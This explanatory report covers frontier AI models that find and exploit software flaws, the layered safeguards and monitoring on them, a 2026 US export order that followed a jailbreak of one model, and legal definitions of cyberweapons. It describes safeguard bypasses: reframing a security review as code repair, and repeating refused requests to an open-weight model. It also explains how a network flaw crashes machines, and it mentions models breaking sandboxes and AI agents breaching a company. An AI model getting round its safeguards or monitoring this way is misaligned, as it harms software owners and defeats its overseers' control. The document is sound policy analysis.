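# Regulating AI models as cyberweapons, and who should patch their vulnerabilities

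## AI models that find and exploit software flaws, and how access to them is guarded

In 2026 several frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) became able to find security flaws in widely used software and write working attacks that exploit them. Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic, does this better than all but the most skilled human experts, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). In June 2026 the US government put Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Claude Fable 5, under export controls for eighteen days, after researchers at Amazon got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. The episode did not settle whether rules written for weapons and sensitive technology can sensibly cover a general-purpose model, or who has to repair a model when someone gets around its protections. The answers depend on how software security works and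 how AI companies deliver their models.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone make it do what its owner did not permit. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver reports which stretches of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of each reported stretch was plausible but never checked the start. An attacker could therefore report a stretch that started about two billion positions away from the real data. At that distance, the subtraction OpenBSD used to compare positions overflowed, so the start appeared to be both before the gap and after everything received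 so far. The code then deleted the only entry in its list, tried to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashed the machine.

An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. In this case, it would be little more than a forged report sent over the network, which an attacker could send again each time the machine restarted. Other flaws let an attacker do more, up to taking full control of the computer.

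Maintainers usually fix a flaw by publishing a patched version of the program, which everyone who runs the program then has to install. Installation can take a long time, and the delay is dangerous because the patch shows where the flaw was. Attackers can sometimes work back from it to an exploit, as Anthropic notes in a post on Fable 5's cyber safeguards. Security researchers call a flaw a zero-day when the people who could fix it haven't yet discovered it, and an N-day when it is public but many machines still lack the patch. To give maintainers time to prepare a fix, people who find a flaw usually report it privately and publish the details later. Anthropic, which uses its own models to search open-source software for flaws, publishes the details no later than 135 days after its report.

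Software vulnerabilities are being found faster than they are fixed. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, about one in eight. Some of the others were presumably reported too recently to have been fixed. But volunteers maintain many of these projects, and even with good bug reports, they still have to fix each bug.

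### Where the skill comes from

Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic write that the company never explicitly trained Mythos Preview, the April 2026 forerunner of Mythos 5, to find and exploit software flaws. The ability followed from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

The researchers placed a program and its source code in a container, an isolated environment with no internet connection. They ran Mythos Preview inside a coding tool in the container and gave it a one-paragraph prompt that amounted to a request to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test each one, and added debugging code where that helped. It then produced either a bug report with a demonstration exploit or a report that it had found nothing. For a large project, the researchers ran many copies of the model at once, each on a different file,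 starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw. A final copy filtered out trivial findings. A thousand such runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total.

Turning a flaw into an exploit is harder than finding the flaw. Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, almost never managed it alone, but Mythos Preview often did. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview in the evening for an exploit and had a complete, working one the next morning.

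In *The Next Mythos Moments*, Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) conclude that advanced cyber capabilities emerge when developers train models to do software engineering. If they are right, a company would find it hard to sell a first-rate programming model that could not also attack software.

Finding and exploiting flaws also helps defenders. Someone has to find a flaw before anyone can repair it, and a working exploit is good evidence that the flaw matters. Companies pay penetration testers to break into their systems with the methods a criminal would use. The difference, according to Anthropic's post on the safeguards, is who is doing the work and under what authority, and the text of a request is poor evidence of either.

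Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain the advantage eventually. They cite the precedent of the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program millions of random inputs and watches for crashes. Attackers did use fuzzers, as people had feared, but fuzzers still became a standard part of defence. The comparison is fair for finding flaws but weaker for exploiting them, because a fuzzer stops at the crash, while a model like Mythos Preview can go on to write the attack. The researchers concede that attackers could have the advantage in the short term if developers release such models carelessly.

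### How a model reaches its users

A trained model consists of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Most of the strongest models are hosted, so the weights stay on the provider's servers and users only send requests and receive answers. The provider can therefore retrain the model, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model at any time.

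A provider can also host a model for vetted partners only. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme that gave companies and maintainers responsible for critical software time to find and fix flaws in it before similar models became common. Partners face fewer restrictions on what they may ask, but they do not get the weights, so the developer can still update the model or cut off a partner.

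Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) describes a narrower arrangement, in which security products run Mythos 5 in the background and give the user only a finished result, such as a suggested patch. The company that builds such a product is a deployer, meaning that it puts someone else's model into its own product or operations. Its customers cannot ask the model for an exploit. Anthropic reasons that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly. This seems right, although a list of unpatched flaws would also help an attacker. Anthropic offers its own scanning product, Claude Security, for code that the customer owns, but this condition does little to restrict scans of open-source code, which anyone can copy.

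Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Once they are released, the developer permanently loses the power to monitor use across all copies, ban users, impose classifiers or updates, and withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. Training a model to refuse harmful requests still has an effect after download, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it with little effort. They may not need to reverse it to get past refusals. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's test tasks, the testers got past the refusals by repeating the request a few times.

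There are still good reasons to want open-weight models. An organisation can run one privately, without sending data back to the developer, and can adapt it to a particular job. The developer cannot change or discontinue the model, so any user, whether a hospital or a criminal, can rely on it staying the same.

### The safeguards on a hosted model

Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, show that a hosted model's behaviour depends on more than its weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report on the two, describes them as configurations of one model with the same weights. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with added safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and gave the Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which has the cyber safeguards lifted. In its launch announcement, Anthropic also promised selected biologists a third configuration,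 with the biology safeguards off and the cyber safeguards on.

Fable 5 scores almost exactly the same on cyber tests as Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, because its safeguards detect the requests and send them to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's deployed weights still have the stronger ability, and only the safeguards prevent users from accessing it.

Anthropic relies on several layers of safeguards, none of them perfect alone, an approach engineers call defence in depth. The first is safety training, which changes the weights so that the model tends to decline dangerous requests.

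Safety classifiers are smaller AI systems that run alongside the main model and block requests and answers they classify as dangerous. Fable 5 screens for cyber misuse in two stages. A probe, a detector that uses the numbers the main model computes internally, screens all traffic. Anything it flags goes to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation. This presumably saves computing power, since the larger classifier processes only flagged traffic. Anthropic trained the classifiers on harmful exchanges, then added attacks from automated red-teamers, programs that search for ways around the safeguards. It gave the most weight to long tasks in which the model acts over many steps, because those make large-scale abuse possible. On most of Anthropic's products, a user who triggers a block is notified and gets an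 answer from Opus 4.8 instead.

The classifiers have to draw lines through a field where nearly everything has two uses. Anthropic's post on the safeguards sorts cyber requests to Fable 5 into four groups:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, theft of data | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot find | Block until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
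| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find, scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow; a block is probably a false alarm |

The line between high and low risk depends partly on what other models can do, so it moves as they improve. A flaw that only Fable 5 could find in June might be easy for competing models to find by December.

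Anthropic deliberately sets the classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band the safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also interrupts more legitimate programming. For Fable 5 the company made it wider than in any earlier launch, and the safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks are narrow, so with a wide margin a small breach may release nothing worse than routine security work. A universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour at once, is much more serious. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, and aims to make jailbreaks take enough time and resources that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses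 them at scale.

Access rules are meant to establish who is using a model, which classifiers do badly. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program reduces safeguards for security teams that apply and pass the company's vetting. In August the programme covered only the Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic's current product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists Mythos 5.2 among the models that security teams can apply to use.

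Monitoring can catch misuse after a model has answered. An attacker can split a job into many requests that each look innocent, and only someone who sees them together will notice. Anthropic therefore requires 30-day storage of all traffic on models of this class, including traffic from Mythos 5's vetted users. It has promised not to train new models on the data and to log every time an employee views it. Some business customers cannot accept this storage, so Anthropic is preparing a system that runs automated checks on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5.2 with no retention, which leaves Anthropic with no stored record of their traffic to search afterwards.

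When monitoring detects abuse, the provider can ban the account, which cuts off its access at once. But a determined attacker may open another account, and can still use any exploit they have already copied.

### Models in December 2026

Anthropic's current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again share one underlying model. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, with safeguards that Anthropic considers equally robust. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, though a model may remember some published flaws from its training data. Tests on simulated networks are less prone to this problem. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards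 disabled, broke through the institute's hardest network in every completed run, without human help and by routes that its designers had not planted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that such progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Open-weight models follow some months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot AI published in November, did about as well as Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. Anyone with the hardware can now run Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June only to vetted partners.

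## The June 2026 export order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, the US government had no regular procedure for stopping the release of an AI model. A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a voluntary framework. Participating developers would let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before anyone else received them.

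According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dawn, reports that the government approved the release, but its only source for this is one unnamed person close to the company.

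### From the release to the shutdown

Within two days, researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to do security work that its safeguards should have blocked. Amazon runs one of the cloud services that offer Anthropic's models, and it had invested $13 billion in the company since 2023, according to GeekWire. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. This account comes from people familiar with Amazon. An earlier report in Fortune (2026) left open whether Amazon had run the tests on its own initiative, because an unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

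Meetings involving Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, followed at the White House on Friday, June 12, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on a copy of the letter, Anthropic now needed an "individually-validated license" to export, re-export or transfer either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign nationals inside the country, so it applied to foreign customers living in the United States and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties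 if the company did not comply.

According to Dawn, Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. He did not explain what prompted the worry or how such users would gain access. The letter appears to have been an "is-informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without a public rule. Commerce had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and specialists in the field doubted that the rules cover remote use of a hosted model.

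The order's terms let Americans keep using both models, but it took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company cut off everyone. Both models were offline within ninety minutes, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit in which the non-profit group seeks government records on the oversight of AI. The defenders for whom Anthropic had built Mythos 5 also lost access. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* reports that even the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, lost the version it had been using.

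### What the administration said, and what Anthropic said

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump and formerly the White House's lead official on AI, gave the administration's side in a post on X on June 13. He wrote that a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak of Fable 5. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him describing the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". According to the post, as quoted by the Washington Examiner, the administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model". Sacks alleged that Amodei called the jailbreak no serious risk and refused to do either. Sacks said the administration turned to export controls reluctantly and only after this refusal. He thought the matter "should be easily resolved" and said the next move was Anthropic's.

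A senior official was harsher the next day, saying that Anthropic's reaction to the warning had led to the order (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). By this account, the government acted at least as much because of how Anthropic responded as because of what the jailbreak could do.

Anthropic had published its own account on the evening of the order. It said that the government had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, that the jailbreak had been used to find a few minor, already known software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without any bypass. The company called the order a misunderstanding and objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over such a finding. It argued that holding every developer to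 that standard would essentially stop new releases across the industry, because no provider can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak.

The two accounts conflict less on the facts than their tone suggests. Anthropic did not deny in its June 12 or June 30 post that Amodei refused to fix or withdraw Fable 5. The administration has not shown that the jailbreak produced anything that other models could not. It is unclear how much time Anthropic had. A person close to the company told Reuters that the administration first made contact on Friday, the day of the order. If that is right, the government issued the order less than a day after its first warning, although Anthropic may already have heard about the finding from Amazon.

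Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on these points in a June 18 letter, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concern, whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to remedy the problem, which technical evaluations the decision was based on, and whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard. They wanted answers by June 26.

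### The Amazon research

Amazon told reporters that it does not share details of its discussions with governments. Much of what the public knows about the research therefore comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws. Anthropic gave her the paper privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that Fable 5 refused a direct request for a security review but did comparable work when the researchers presented the job as ordinary code repair. The flaws were either already public or planted by the researchers in new code, and turning the model's output into test scripts still took some manual work.

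Moussouris denies that this was a bypass. Defenders need a model that repairs bugs, explains why a repair matters and tests whether it worked, and in her view removing that ability would make the model worse at defence. She told *The Atlantic*, as quoted by Willison (2026), that she had seen "the model working as intended" and that Anthropic was not paying her.

She has strong credentials: she created the Pentagon's first programme to reward people who report security flaws, and she sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her to review the research, and she had spent years renegotiating an international export-control agreement whose wording threatened defensive security work. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, supports her reading and said he had also reviewed the research. TechSpot quotes him as saying it contained "some valid findings but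 no unique capabilities" that could justify such a reaction.

Anthropic later tested the report's examples on other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same flaws as Fable 5. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic's first statement did not mention. Every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

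These results are good evidence that the jailbreak in Amazon's examples gave an attacker almost no capability beyond what other available tools offered. Because the flaws were easy, the results are weaker evidence of what the jailbreak could do with hard ones, and a defender of the order could reasonably worry that it would have worked on those too. A better test would use code with a flaw that only a Mythos-class model can find, and compare Fable 5 with its weaker rivals. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post describes no such test. The House members were still asking for the government's evaluations almost a week after the order.

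The term "cyber weapon" overstates what anyone has publicly shown. But Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop something the company had set them to stop. Anthropic describes the behaviour as a borderline case within its safety margin, which consists of requests that are probably harmless.

### Other explanations for the order

A jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to bypass and was available only to vetted partners. A possible reason appears in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published on June 13. It cited one person familiar with the matter as saying that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. The source did not identify the group or explain how it gained access. Anthropic replied that the White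 House had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) later described the concern differently, as a worry that some of Anthropic's partners were too close to China, reportedly a reference to a South Korean telecommunications provider. That is a much weaker claim than an intrusion by a Chinese group. The first story also describes Mythos as a model launched in April, which fits Mythos Preview better than Mythos 5, then four days old. The suspicion may have influenced the order, particularly since Lutnick's letter mentioned foreign military intelligence, but nobody has published evidence that a Chinese group used either model the order covered.

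Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said at a hearing on June 11 that General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA, had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. *The Economist* repeated the remark on June 14 in an article about the export order. The CyberSec Guru's *The Mythos/NSA Breach Claim* (2026) traces the claim to that single second-hand remark and finds no incident report or technical bulletin behind it. Even if Warner reported the conversation accurately, a test of Mythos with its full abilities would reveal little about what a member of the public could get Fable 5 to do.

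It is unclear whether Anthropic's well-documented dispute with the Pentagon influenced the order. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. On the night of June 13 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "every passing day proves" he had been right to end the government's contract with the company. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that an administration official said the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's finding that those models could do the same work.

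Sacks denied any connection between the order and the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models two weeks later after talks with the government, which gives his denial some support. Hostility towards Anthropic may have made officials quicker to act or less willing to listen, but the public evidence for this is circumstantial.

### How the government lifted the order

On June 14 more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked Lutnick to remove the restrictions. Anthropic's technical staff went to the Commerce Department the next day, and the two sides talked almost daily after that.

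The government first eased the order on Friday, June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. More than 100 US companies and government agencies regained access, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Lutnick kept the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, which was meant for everyone and had more safeguards than Mythos 5, stayed offline.

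Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30. According to the letter, which Frenkel and Swanson of *The New York Times* saw, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks in the models and address them, to work with the government on protocols and standards for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to revisit the decision if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide from July 1, with a new classifier aimed at the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other partners, including those abroad.

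Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments. It promised to give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them. It would also notify officials of significant jailbreaks, share the new safeguards it built in response, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. The list contains no deadlines or amounts. Anthropic also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Another part of the department had treated the protections as inadequate.

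Much of the record is still not public. Bloomberg published the June 12 letter, and reporters have quoted passages from the two later letters. But when Protect Democracy sued on September 1, the government had not revealed which organisations it had approved on June 26 or how it had chosen them. Protect Democracy had asked four agencies on August 7 for the rules and terms of the wider system for reviewing models, and it said none had produced any documents.

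### The choice of law and the meaning of a fix

The order did not match the danger that Sacks described. He objected to a jailbreak that any user of Fable 5 could try, whereas Lutnick's letter restricted access by nationality. If Anthropic had been able to verify users' nationality, it could have shut out its own foreign engineers and allied governments while leaving the model, and the jailbreak, available to every American. In The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner called export control "very poorly suited" to the government's aim, because allies were supposed to be using these models for cyber defence.

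Anthropic wants officials to be able to block unsafe releases under a statute, through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the administration had a plausible legal basis for at least some controls, but that Congress should write a proper framework. The disagreement is therefore largely over what kind of law should govern these models, and whether export law is adequate.

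It is just as unclear what Anthropic could have done to satisfy Sacks's demand for a fix. Moussouris argues that nobody can meaningfully fix the behaviour in the Amazon paper. Anthropic's new classifier blocks the reported technique almost every time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming more often, and users may find other techniques. In the published passages of his letters, Lutnick does not say how reliably a safeguard must work, or whether a developer has to stop one technique, every variation on it, or the underlying capability.

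## What counts as a cyberweapon, and where a line for AI models could be drawn

David Sacks compared the jailbroken Fable 5 to a cyber weapon, but Lutnick issued the June order under the Commerce Department's export regulations, which mainly cover civilian and dual-use goods, rather than the State Department's arms rules. Weapons, munitions, dual-use items and ordinary security tools carry different legal duties, and a general-purpose model does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

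### Weapons, munitions, dual-use items and security tools

In ordinary speech, a weapon is anything that people make or use to do harm. Legal definitions are narrower. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) notes that domestic laws often define weapons by their physical mechanism, such as a firearm's use of an explosive to expel a projectile. The law of war deals more with effects and use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and Gupta and Reddie argue that code can be a weapon in this sense. But these reviews cover what states acquire for war, so they would not apply to a company that sells a programming model to banks, or to a ransomware gang that misuses it.

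A munition is an item on a government's list of military goods, software or technology. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research centre on security and technology, US law defines a "defense article" as an item described on the US Munitions List. Whether an item is a munition therefore depends on a government's decision, not on whether it can hurt someone. Military body armour can be listed, and using a kitchen knife to kill doesn't make it a munition.

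According to CSET, Americans need authorisation to give a foreign person any help or training in using a defense article. If the State Department listed Mythos 5 as one, Anthropic's support staff would need authorisation to show a foreign hospital how to use it to scan the hospital's own software for flaws.

A dual-use item has both civilian and military uses. Governments list the sensitive ones, usually with technical parameters, and exporters may need a licence for anything that meets them. About forty states coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has one list for munitions and another for dual-use goods. Governments can also control unlisted items through "catch-all" rules, which depend on who will receive an item and what they will use it for. These rules traditionally cover uses in nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and the missiles that deliver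 them, but not cyberattacks. US law also restricts support for foreign military intelligence, the danger Lutnick named in his letter.

Ordinary security tools, such as fuzzers and programs that check for weak passwords, are not in any special legal category. Defenders use them on systems they have permission to test, and most of the tools need no export licence. But attackers often need the same functions, as the long dispute over Wassenaar's "intrusion software" entries showed.

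### Design, use and capability

A law could define a cyberweapon by what its makers designed it to do, what people do with it, or what it can do.

Export lists classify software mostly by what it was designed for. According to SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and arms transfers, an entry can describe the software directly, or it can cover software "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a controlled item. Technology, meaning information such as blueprints, formulae and technical data, is covered only if it is "required" to reach the performance that makes an item sensitive. Since 2019 the Wassenaar munitions list has also included software specially designed or modified for military offensive cyber operations.

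Gupta and Reddie define AI weaponisation as "the intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to cause physical, digital or psychological harm, to create a decisive advantage in conflict, or to materially facilitate such effects. They include capability because intent is hard to prove and a rule based on intent alone would do little to prevent harm. On their account, a system that can generate zero-day exploits has a weaponised capability whatever its developer intended.

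The table applies each definition to seven test objects.

| Object | Designed to attack? | Used to attack? | Able to attack? | Definition it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet-type worm | Yes | Yes, once someone releases it | Only certain targets, until they have patches | Capability: the weapon expires |
| Commercial spyware | Built to break in, but sold for police work | Depends on the customer | Yes | Design: the seller states a lawful purpose |
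| Public penetration-testing kit | No, built for authorised tests | Depends on the user | Yes, through known flaws | Use: the same download is both tool and weapon |
| Automated bug finder | No | Rarely by itself | It finds flaws but does not exploit them | Capability, if finding flaws is enough |
| Mythos 5 | No | Intended for defence by vetted partners | Yes | Design: the ability came from general training |
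| Fable 5 | No | Varies from one conversation to the next | The weights can; the safeguards block most of it | Use, and capability unless the rule says what to measure |
| Weaker open-weight model with good supporting software | The model no, the software perhaps | Depends on the user | More than the model alone | Capability, if testers examine only the model |

Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged uranium centrifuges in Iran and came to light in 2010, is the easiest case. Its makers built it to damage particular machinery, and someone released it for that purpose. It also spread to many other computers but did no such damage there, because they did not control that machinery. Patches have since closed the flaws it used, so under a definition based only on capability, Stuxnet has largely stopped being a weapon.

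Companies that sell phone spyware to governments say they design it to help police catch criminals. A regulator who judged spyware by this stated purpose would allow it, but judging it by function would mean treating it as a program for breaking into other people's phones. It is also unclear whether spying is the kind of harm that makes software a weapon. Gupta and Reddie's examples of digital harm are destroying data, disabling infrastructure and disrupting networks, and spyware normally does none of these.

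A definition based on capability can also easily cover too much, including ordinary security tools. Metasploit is a free collection of working exploits for known flaws that anyone can download, and defenders depend on it. Wassenaar avoids this problem because it generally exempts software in the public domain. Gupta and Reddie include no such exemption, and one of their examples of facilitating harm is a model that autonomously discovers software vulnerabilities. Taken literally, that example would classify the AI scanners that companies sell to defenders as weapons.

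The design definition does not work for general-purpose models, because hacking skill like that of Mythos Preview comes from general training. SIPRI suggests looking for intent in how a developer selects and labels training data. That could work for a narrow system. Gupta and Reddie describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers, which leaves little doubt about its purpose. The same inspection would reveal little about the intent behind a model trained to write software. A design test could catch a modest model that a small company had trained to write exploits, but miss a much stronger one that had learned to write them through general training.

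Mythos 5 does not meet the test just because Anthropic "modified" it by lifting its cyber safeguards. Anthropic did this for defenders, and lifting a restriction does not create the underlying skill.

Defining a cyberweapon by its use suits criminal law better than release decisions. The executive order of June 2, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Prosecutors can act once somebody has committed a crime, but a government has to decide whether a company may release a model before anyone has used it, and the same model may be used both to repair a payroll system and to attack one.

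Only the capability definition fits a model like Mythos 5. But capability comes in degrees, and almost any good programming model can find some flaws. Gupta and Reddie's definition depends on the word "materially", which they explain as a material reduction in the skill, time or resources an attack takes, but they do not say how large the reduction has to be. Without a threshold, the definition cannot separate Mythos 5 from the small, cheap models that reproduced the findings in Amazon's report.

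A regulator also has to decide what to measure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights but different safeguards. Gupta and Reddie count a capability if it is immediate or if a trivial modification would unlock it. By this test, Fable 5 would be a weapon if it is easy to jailbreak and otherwise a commercial product, so a newly published prompt could change its legal status.

Testing a weaker model alone may understate what people can do with it, because supporting software can give it tools, notes on its earlier work and many attempts at the same problem. In *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, Johnson (2026) reports growing concern among researchers about cheaper and more efficient models. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) argues that review should cover the whole system, including its tools, data and permissions, and that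 whoever assembles the system should be accountable for it. The principle is sound, but it would give regulators far more to test, because a single open-weight model can be part of thousands of different systems.

### Training compute

The oldest proposed threshold is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. President Biden's 2023 executive order set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion. President Trump revoked that order, but some state laws and federal proposals use the same figure, and the European Union's AI Act uses 10^25.

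De Mooy explains that compute is an attractive measure because developers can measure it, know it before training starts, and need expensive hardware to reach a high figure. Gupta and Reddie add that it suits export agencies, which are used to writing numerical limits and licensing equipment shipments. They call the resulting policy a mirage because officials began to treat compute, which is easy to count, as if it were the danger itself.

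In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, many of them far less. A law with that threshold would not have covered these models, including some that had advanced the frontier.

The disclosure does not show that Mythos 5 was among them. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), points out that "most" leaves room for Mythos and Fable to have used more. He also argues that a compute limit could still cover the more dangerous models. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations, and training methods that became available later in 2026 are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10^26 operations to match Fable 5, and more to match Fable 5.2. Nesov's figures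 are guesses, and even if they are right, one more gain in efficiency would bring a model as capable as Fable 5 below the limit.

Lowering the training-compute threshold would help for a time. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company has proposed 10^25 FLOPs since June, according to a Chinese-language report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said a rule based only on 10^26 would have missed the incident in which OpenAI's AI agents breached the AI company Hugging Face. He also expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals. The proposal deserves some credit because it would burden the company making it, but a lower threshold would also cover more models with no unusual skill at hacking.

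Compute thresholds miss small, specialised systems. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military uses models with only millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models, on modest portable hardware. These are battlefield systems, not hacking tools, but they show that a model can be militarily useful without being large. A developer can also avoid the threshold by splitting up training so that no single run crosses it, or by improving a finished model with additional training that takes little compute. De Mooy therefore treats compute as a way to identify which models need a closer look. That seems right, provided that regulators lower the threshold regularly and have another way to catch dangerous models below it.

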